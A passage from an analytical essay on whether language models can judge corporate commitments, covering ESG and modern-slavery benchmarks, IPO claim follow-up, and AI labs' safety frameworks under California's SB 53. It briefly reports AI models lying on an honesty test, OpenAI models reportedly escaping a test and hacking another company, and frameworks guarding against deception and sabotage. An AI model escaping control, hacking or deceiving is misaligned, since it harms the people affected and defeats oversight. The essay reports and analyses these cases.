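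A monitor that made this mistake could credit a coal company with a plan to phase out coal. Lee and Kim plausibly conclude that the models overreacted to the vocabulary of climate action, but the models had only to judge whether the paragraph "concerns climate commitments and actions", not whose they were. The paragraph does concern climate actions and describes them as "very challenging actions".

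A better question for both passages would be, "Does the company say what it has done, regularly does or will do?" The correct answer is yes for the safety training and no for the United Nations pathway. Lee and Kim did not test such a question, so it is unclear whether the models would have answered it correctly.

### Vague claims about modern slavery

Australian law requires companies with annual revenue above A$100 million to report what they are doing about modern slavery, such as forced labour, in their operations and supply chains. For *AIMS.au*, Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) collected 5,731 of these statements, containing more than 800,000 sentences. They turned the law's requirements into eleven questions, and annotators marked the sentences that helped answer each one.

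In PromiseEval, a vague promise still counts as a promise. Under the AIMS.au guidelines, annotators should look for concrete supporting evidence and treat vague claims as irrelevant. Bora and colleagues illustrate this rule with invented sentences for the question about remediation, meaning help for victims.

| Type | Example | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | "We established a remediation fund for affected workers and provided support services." | Yes |
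| Ambiguous, because it lacks context | "...we will directly address violations when needed." | No |
| Vague in any context | "Remediation actions are a key priority for us." | No |
| Distracting | "We deeply believe in the need for concrete remedies..." | No |

The ambiguous sentence would almost certainly be labeled a promise in PromiseEval. A model trained on one dataset would therefore learn to label such sentences in a way that is wrong under the other dataset's labels.

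It is not always obvious whether a statement is concrete or vague. For the question about reducing risks, a relevant example mentions "progress in implementing our Modern Slavery Policy" and an updated whistleblowing policy, while the vague example is "We have made sure that our suppliers comply with our policies." But an outsider could disprove the vague example by finding one supplier that didn't comply, whereas almost anything could count as "progress". The annotators agreed least on this question, with a kappa of 0.58, compared with an average of 0.74.

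Bora and colleagues hired an annotation company to label most of the statements but had their own trained analysts prepare the 50-statement test set. The table compares GPT-4o, given a condensed version of the annotators' instructions, with a small Llama model fine-tuned on the hired annotators' labels. Both models received up to 100 words of surrounding text with each sentence.

| Question | GPT-4o, zero-shot (F1) | Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned (F1) |
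|---|---|---|
| Which company is reporting? | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| What are its supply chains? | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Where are the risks? | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| What is it doing to reduce them? | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| How does it help victims? | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| How does it check that its actions work? | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| How did it consult the companies it owns? | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Average of all eleven questions | 0.60 | 0.72 |

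Fine-tuning let Llama, a very small model, beat the much larger GPT-4o overall. BERT, which is smaller still, also averaged 0.72. But most of Llama's advantage came from questions about facts, such as the company's identity and supply chains. On the three questions about actions (reducing risks, helping victims and checking results), Llama led by only 0.04 to 0.07, and GPT-4o did better on consultation. Training on tens of thousands of pages therefore helped least with sentences about actions, which are the most like commitments.

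Including the surrounding text raised GPT-4o's average from 0.54 to 0.60. (The paper gives the lower figure as 0.439, apparently a misprint, since the eleven scores average 0.539.) The older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.39 to 0.13 with the same text because it marked nearly every sentence as relevant.

These scores do not show whether a model can recognise vagueness. The test had only two labels, relevant and irrelevant, so a model got the same credit for rejecting an empty pledge as for rejecting a sentence about lawnmower sales. The annotators also did not distinguish past actions from future plans. "We trained our buyers last year" and "We will train our buyers next year" could both be labelled relevant, although only the second is a promise.

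*Judging by the Rules* (2025) makes the labelling conventions explicit by giving the model expert-written rules for each question, along with the sentence and its context. The model learns to answer yes or no and to justify its answer by those rules. A reviewer can then see which rule the model cited, although a convincing justification doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

### Did the company deliver?

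In PromiseEval, the evidence for a promise comes from the same report as the promise, so it can show that a company has started to act, but not that it finished. A 2022 review by Freya Dinshaw and co-authors, which Bora and colleagues cite, followed promises from one modern slavery statement to the next. It covered statements by 92 companies and found that more than half of the promised actions had not happened by the time of the later statements.

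In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this kind of follow-up. They used the documents that companies file before an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. Annotators found 5,066 forward-looking claims in 50 filings and sorted 1,000 of them by how easily an outsider could check them. A plan to launch a product in a named country by a certain date counts as directly verifiable, "We aim to expand into international markets" as indirectly verifiable, and "We strive to revolutionize sustainable living" as aspirational.

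Models did very poorly at finding the claims in complete filings. For each of the ten models, at least 82% of the passages it picked out did not match a claim in the gold labels, and the best F1 was 0.28. PromiseEval avoids much of this problem because, in every language except Chinese, its annotators chose report sections likely to contain promises.

In the follow-up test, the models received the claims, so they only had to judge the outcomes. The annotators used the companies' later filings, while the models received up to eight passages from filings and the web. The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 claims for which the annotators and two of the models chose each outcome.

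| Outcome | Annotators | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 36.9 | 20.8 | 50.7 |
| Partly delivered | 29.6 | 24.8 | 7.7 |
| Not delivered | 3.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Reversed | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Impossible to determine | 29.7 | 40.4 | 25.3 |
| No usable answer | – | 13.6 | 13.9 |

The models' accuracy ranged from 18% to 44%. Always answering "delivered" would have scored 37%, only about 7 points below the best model. Some of the errors were missing answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave a usable judgment on only 67% of the claims. The test included none of the leading models of late 2026.

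The annotators found only 38 claims that a company had failed to deliver or had reversed. This is a far lower rate than in the Australian review, but the claims are different. Many IPO claims are beliefs about the market that commit the company to nothing. Some failures may also be missing from the sources. The annotators could not count a claim as undelivered just because it was absent from later filings, and a company has little reason to announce that it has dropped a plan. Some of the 297 claims with no clear outcome may therefore be broken promises, and even a better model could not identify them from the same filings.

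## AI companies' safety frameworks graded by human experts

AI companies choose both the promises in their safety frameworks and the wording, as companies do in ESG reports. But the promises in a safety framework concern severe harm from AI models, and since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large AI company for breaking those promises. Experts have graded these documents by hand, so their grades are an obvious candidate for testing how well language models read the frameworks.

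### From the Seoul commitments to safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies that have since adopted similar documents.

Publishing a safety framework became a shared commitment at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to publish frameworks on severe risks before the next summit, in France. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory has to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it will stay below them. If it cannot stay below them, it must not develop or deploy the model. A note at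 the end adds, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A framework that met this condition would contain at least some substantive promises.

The same text gives the signatories plenty of discretion. It uses "as appropriate" four times and lets their approaches "evolve in the future" as long as they publish their reasons. It also sets no penalty for ignoring the commitments.

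Most frameworks use "if-then" rules. The company names a few dangers, typically models helping with biological or chemical weapons, aiding cyberattacks, or escaping human control. It then describes the capability levels at which a model would become dangerous and the safeguards it would apply at each. Many also cover who in the company decides on a release and what the public will learn about the tests.

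### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

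SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and cybersecurity, but doesn't set how strict the approach must be. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could comply by writing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, and that it could drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Dropping a commitment is slightly harder than the group suggests, because the company must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

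Under section 22757.15, a company that fails "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also exempted false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. As written, this exemption covers what a company says about its compliance but not the failure to comply, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still face a penalty.

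New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to write and follow a framework and, unlike SB 53, sets criteria for its contents. Signing is voluntary, since the Code is only one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. A signatory that ignored its framework would therefore risk a fine for breaching the Act, but not simply for breaking its commitment. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

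California's rules may soon become stricter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked another company. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the governor ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations.

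### The incentive to hedge

SB 53 legally binds a company to its framework but doesn't require the framework's wording to be firm. A company that writes "we will run the Orchid test before each release" breaks the law if it skips the test once. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend writing "we may consider running the Orchid test", which lets the company skip the test every time.

Two accusations against OpenAI by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, show how much the wording matters. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and called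 its framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Other safety researchers found the wording clear. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The second accusation concerns a more specific promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, which says that the company will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that by mid-September the company had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. But anyone could check the published reports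 and see that the tiers were missing. The Midas Project would have had much less evidence for its accusation if OpenAI had promised only to "assess risks appropriately".

Anthropic also has two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is its framework for SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains, in Anthropic's words, "our voluntary safety policy". In an article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that the legally binding document is much thinner. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

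This is what one would expect if liability encouraged hedging, but it isn't strong evidence. Two months later Anthropic also weakened the voluntary policy, dropping its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Competition can explain that change more easily than fear of a fine under SB 53. A fine of $1 million isn't much of a threat to companies of this size. They may worry more about a public accusation, which vague wording also helps protect them from.

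### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and co-authors have graded these frameworks in the most detail, continuing work that the organisation SaferAI began in 2024. Their 2026 assessment covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks after making the Seoul commitments. Six others, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had promised a framework but not published one.

Stelling and co-authors took their 65 criteria from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups:

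- **Identification:** how the company finds risks, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.
- **Analysis:** how much risk it accepts, and what measurements would show that a model has gone too far.
- **Treatment:** its safeguards, and how it checks that they work.
- **Governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what outsiders get to see.

Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 50% that it gives decent information with important gaps. More important criteria carry more weight within their group, and the four groups count equally towards the overall score.

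| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
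| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median overall score is 18%. These scores look dismal partly because the standard is so high. The criteria describe what industries with decades of experience do, and for some of them, such as putting a number on the acceptable risk from an AI model, the necessary methods may not exist yet. A fairer comparison is with what the companies already do. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. (SaferAI had contributed to the process of writing the framework of G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third.)

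One researcher gave the initial scores for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. The team published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores, with quotations from the frameworks.

This procedure is good for catching slips, but it doesn't show how much experts working separately would agree. The reviewers started from an existing score, so there is no second set of independent scores for calculating Krippendorff's alpha. Stelling and co-authors acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree, for instance about whether a framework addresses a subject "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%).

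### How wording changes a score

Stelling and co-authors score discretionary language such as "we may consider" below firm commitments such as "we will". They reason that a framework should let outsiders see in advance what a company will do about a risk, and outsiders can't tell this from the word "may".

Google DeepMind lost marks for weakening its wording on the criterion for checking that safeguards still work. Its earlier framework said that a model's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use, "will be updated through red-teaming", or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The next version said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". "May" is weaker than "will", and the condition lets Google DeepMind decide when an update is necessary. The framework still scored 50% on this criterion, presumably because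 it describes a way of revisiting safeguards.

Specificity also matters. On measures to protect its models from theft, xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0%. Amazon described its security over nearly three pages, naming specific encryption standards, and scored 74%. The difference in score does not depend on "will" or "may". An auditor could check whether Amazon uses the encryption it names, but would struggle to prove that xAI's standards were not "appropriate".

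Firmness has less influence on scores for other criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all scored 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short, though their promises would score quite differently on firmness alone. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its highest level of capability, but its commitment doesn't cover withdrawing models already in use. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta's promise is firm, but it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from it.

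### The case for flexible wording

Stelling and co-authors concede that a company can be held accountable without firm public wording, because an outside auditor with access to its records could verify what it does. Some of their criteria give credit for such audits, but few companies offer them. G42 commits to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework" and scored 90% for external review. Anthropic promised a review about once a year but limited it to whether the company had followed its procedures, which earned 75%.

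Gallagher points out that a compliance audit is only as good as the framework it checks against. A company with an undemanding framework will pass. This is a strong objection to audits like G42's, which check compliance, but a weaker one to audits of whether the safeguards work. Those audits require some agreed idea of what "working" means, which the auditor may have to supply.

The argument for flexibility is that people know little about how to measure these risks. A company that promises a particular test today may find in six months that the test is useless, and would then have to waste effort on it or break its promise. Governments face a similar problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, because acting too early could entrench bad policy and acting too late could leave the public exposed. It says California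 still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework should be. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Gallagher, considers the law's lack of prescriptions a strength for the same reason.

A firm promise can also distort the measurement that triggers it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in. Still, an "if-then" promise is weak if the company has a strong reason never to find that its condition has been met. In discussing the new version of Anthropic's policy, GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, though it worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

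These arguments support flexibility about methods much better than flexibility about disclosure. A company can stay free to choose its tests and still commit firmly to publishing, before each release, which tests it ran, what they found and why it chose them. The immaturity of the science therefore doesn't justify wording such as "we may share our findings". Stelling and co-authors find that current frameworks suit internal learning better than outside accountability, but they leave open which purpose the frameworks should serve.

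### Grading conduct instead of words

A high grade for wording doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. Stelling and co-authors may overrate a company that writes well but does little, and underrate one with strong private practices but a short document. They also check whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn a high score for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to matter.

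Gallagher describes two cases in which a company's conduct didn't match the wording of its commitment. In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said that the rule didn't apply to coding models. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones. xAI's rule set a numerical limit, so the only dispute was whether an exception existed, while people could also argue about what Google meant by "material".

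In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues graded the conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments the companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated images. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They used an AI search tool to find extra documents but reviewed them themselves.

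The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

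The vague commitments have the opposite problem. Two of the questions are whether a company takes steps to protect children and whether it advances AI safety research, and almost any large AI company can point to something that counts. A hollow commitment is easy to present as kept, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence of good conduct. Wang and colleagues had to invent a decidable test because the original text didn't provide one. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

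The AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, considers companies' safety research and reports on their models as well as their frameworks. Its Winter 2025 edition rated Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and co-authors put Meta one point ahead. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Google DeepMind's framework relies more than Meta's on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

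### Expert grades as a test for language models

The framework grades are better for testing a language model than most of the labels used for climate and ESG reports. The experts scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores, each with a checklist and a written reason. A tester could give a model the same framework and checklist, compare its score with the experts', and check whether the two relied on the same passages. The experts also read whole documents, so they could notice when a condition on one page weakened a promise on another.

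The grades do not include a label for each sentence. Each score covers everything a framework contains on a subject, and it combines firmness with specificity and completeness. "We will have outsiders review our safeguards" is firm but vague. "We may ask an accredited laboratory to attack our safeguards every March and publish its report" is detailed but leaves the company free to do nothing. Both could plausibly score 25%, so a model that matched the score would not have shown that it could tell vagueness from a lack of commitment.

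The quotations in the written reasons fill part of this gap because they identify sentences that raised or lowered a score. But the researchers chose them to explain their decisions. A sentence they didn't quote might be firm, hollow or irrelevant to the criteria, so a tester couldn't treat it as a negative example.

All twelve companies got 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, and none got more than 10% for finding unknown kinds of risk. A program that gave every framework 0% would match the experts' grades exactly on the first criterion and to within 10 percentage points on the second, so a test of language models would have to give extra weight to the criteria on which companies differ.

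The tester would also need the exact versions that the experts graded. For example, the experts graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so a model given version 3.0 could correctly disagree with them. Because the scores and reasons are public, newer models may have been trained on them and could do well from memory. Having at least two people independently label the sentences afresh would avoid both problems, and would show for the first time how often experts agree on which of these promises are firm.

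## AI companies' safety frameworks coded by language models

Expert grades apply to one version of a safety framework, and companies keep publishing new versions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and co-authors note that some companies appear to have weakened commitments without explaining why, but they compared versions for only two companies. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) extended the comparison to seven companies and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for much of the coding. The study is the most detailed published case of a language model judging the promises in these documents. But nobody has checked Claude's labels against independent human labels, so the study is better evidence about the frameworks than about how well Claude reads them.

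### What the model had to label

Zhu collected every public version of twelve companies' frameworks and each company's own account of what it had changed. Seven companies had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven.

A sentence counts as a commitment if the company is its grammatical subject and it contains a word such as "will", "aim" or "may", or if the company describes a practice in the present tense. The codebook excludes descriptions of risks, definitions, other people's duties and reports of past tests. It ranks obligation strength on four levels:

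1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a present-tense practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Some common wording doesn't fit this scale. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it "should make a strong attempt" to keep changes in its safeguards from raising the level of risk, but the scale doesn't include "should". Anthropic also writes "we will strive to", which a literal coder would put on the top level because of "will", although the company promises only to try.

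A change to a commitment is material if it affects at least one of six things. The table illustrates them with the invented pledge about the Orchid test.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company tests every new model | It tests every new flagship model |
| Threshold or trigger | It withholds a model that answers more than 50 questions | More than 100 questions |
| Actor | An outside laboratory runs the test | The company's own team runs it |
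| Obligation strength | "We will run the test" | "We aim to run the test" |
| Disclosure | The company publishes the score | It shows the score to regulators |
| Consequence | It withholds a dangerous model | It adds safeguards and releases the model |

Only one of the six categories of change concerns the strength of the verb. According to Zhu, most material changes are changes of scope, actor or consequence, so a program that compared only modal words would miss them. Vagueness has no separate category, so if "run the Orchid test" became "assess the model", a coder would have to record the lost detail as a change of scope or threshold.

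For each commitment, the coder looks for its counterpart in the next version and chooses one of six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A relocated commitment now appears only in a separate document or among recommendations that don't bind the company. A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.

The last label records whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about the change. These real examples show how the labels work.

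| Company | Change | Outcome | In the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | For high-risk models, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations" | Weakened | Announced |
| Microsoft | It will discuss improving the framework every twelve months instead of every six | Weakened | Partially announced, as "adjusting the update cadence" |
| OpenAI | A promise to keep enabling outside research and government access became an optional clause on outside evaluation | Weakened | Silent |
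| Anthropic | It no longer promises to keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Silent |
| xAI | A limit on how often a model may lie in the MASK test became a general standard of acceptable risk | Weakened | No account published |

Microsoft only partially announced its change, because readers can't tell from "adjusting" whether the discussions will become more or less frequent. In both versions, Microsoft says it "will" hold them.

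### Two changes by Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. One change, for which Stelling and co-authors had marked it down, weakened the wording on safety cases from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

1. **Match the passages.** Both deal with updating a safety case, so the second is the counterpart of the first.
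2. **Compare the strength.** "Will" is on the top level and "may" on the third, so the change is material.
3. **Check the other dimensions.** "If deemed necessary" also adds a condition, and the company decides whether the condition is met.
4. **Choose the outcome.** Both differences give the company more freedom, so the commitment is weakened.
5. **Read the company's account.** None of the 17 weakenings in this revision was fully announced, so this one was either silent or partially announced.

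The other change affects the threshold at which a model's contribution to AI research would become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, a model reached this threshold if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the phrase is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

1. **Match the passages.** Both define the first capability level for AI research.
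2. **Compare the strength.** No word of duty has changed, so this comparison finds nothing.
3. **Check the other dimensions.** The threshold has lost its figure and its dates, which makes it harder for an outsider to show that a model has crossed it.
4. **Choose the outcome.** Zhu's label is "weakened".
5. **Read the company's account.** Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels. Readers would know that the definitions had changed but would not expect one to have become vaguer, so the change is partially announced.

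The label is probably right, but the missing "2x" is weak support for it. Under the codebook, an item introduced by "e.g." illustrates a rule, and dropping it is not a material change. The new baseline is a better reason for the label, although its effect is uncertain. If progress before 2020 was slower, a model might reach the new threshold sooner.

The strongest reason is that the old definition covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development in this way, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used". Zhu doesn't mention this difference in the published note on the change. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind would have had to act once a model could cause the acceleration, but under version 3.0 it can wait until the acceleration has happened.

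Both examples also fit poorly with the codebook's definition of a commitment. The company is not the grammatical subject of either, and the second is a definition, which the codebook excludes. A coder who followed the written rule exactly would have left them out, but Zhu was right to include them, because a safety framework without its thresholds would commit the company to very little.

### How much had changed, and how much was silent

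Zhu calls the main measure the silent revision rate (SRR) and calculates it in two ways:

SRR<sub>strict</sub> = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

SRR<sub>lenient</sub> = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind's move to version 3.0 involved 32 material changes, of which 8 were announced, 11 partially announced and 13 silent. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is 75% (24 of 32), and the lenient rate, which doesn't, is 41% (13 of 32). The table gives the results for all twelve pairs. "Weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

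| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
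| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

Across the eight revisions with an account of the changes, companies left 30% of material changes unmentioned and mentioned another 34% only in general terms. The strict reading counts both groups as silent, for a total of 64%, while the lenient reading counts only the first.

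Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Including the 173 new commitments among the changes lowers that share to about 48%. Neither percentage measures whether a framework became weaker overall, because a company can add five trivial promises and drop one that mattered. Anthropic's two revisions account for 117 of the 306 changes, and excluding them lowers the 75% figure to 67%.

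Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to make the direction clear when they weakened a commitment. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may prefer to describe what they have added.

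An outside description of Google DeepMind's later revision shows how such changes can escape attention. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, lists two main changes, both improvements: the company starts tracking a risk at an earlier stage and sets a higher security standard against misuse. Zhu also found that the revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, but it did weaken six, and Google DeepMind had not fully announced any of them.

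The rates depend partly on how finely a coder divides the text. If a company rewrites one section and mentions the rewrite only vaguely, a coder who splits that section into six commitments will count six partially announced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if any of its changes were announced, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

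The revision with the most material changes was Anthropic's February 2026 update of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

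A search for "will" would not distinguish Anthropic's old commitment on pausing from its new one, because both use the word. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote "we will pause training" for cases where a model in training reached a certain capability before the required security was in place. The pause would last until that security was in place. The closest passage in version 3.0 reads, "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed". It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only until the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic therefore has much more control over whether the new commitment ever applies.

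Version 3.0 is also hard for a model to read because much of its demanding language is not binding. The industry recommendations repeatedly say that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its systems are safe. A careless reader could mistake these for Anthropic's own duties, much as the models tested on ESGU-Bench mistook a United Nations pathway for a company's own climate action. Anthropic describes the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". By contrast, its promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months is firm and easy to check.

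Of the 86 material changes in this revision, 28 were announced, 31 were partially announced and 27 were silent. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued at length that some of the old requirements might be impossible for one company to meet and that it had adopted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu counts that explanation as an announcement of several separate losses, including the removal of the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights", which has no counterpart in version 3.0. The passage Zhu cites doesn't mention deleting anything, and few readers would guess from "more realistic" that this promise had gone. It still counts as an announcement because the codebook allows a description of a whole class of commitments if it correctly gives the direction of change.

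Human readers agree with Zhu about the main change. GovAI calls version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far and discusses the old commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and includes a call to reverse changes made in version 3.0. This agreement is some evidence that the coding captures the most important change in a document, but it isn't evidence about the dozens of smaller ones.

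Anthropic made later revisions easier to follow by publishing redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit. Anthropic (2026) described the change from 3.0 to 3.1 as "two minor updates" that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. Zhu traced this pair of versions separately and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. Both descriptions can be reasonable, because a change can be material under the codebook and still be small. The redline for this revision shows all five changes, but Anthropic's written summaries do not fully describe two of them.

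Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. California's SB 53 requires only a justification for material changes, and the EU Code of Practice requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. A redline would meet most of the proposed requirement, but readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

### Consistent labels, uncertain accuracy

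A system built on Claude Fable 5.1 helped with the first pass, which gave each of the 710 commitments a set of labels, a reason and the relevant quotations. A program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Zhu then examined 244 of the commitments individually and accepted the other 466 after a check of 45 of them led to one change.

To test the labels, Zhu ran the same model three more times on all 710 rows and gave a sample of 50 to two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The table shows how closely the labels agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The last column covers only commitments for which the coder had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent.

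| Comparison | Is the change material? | Outcome | Was it announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
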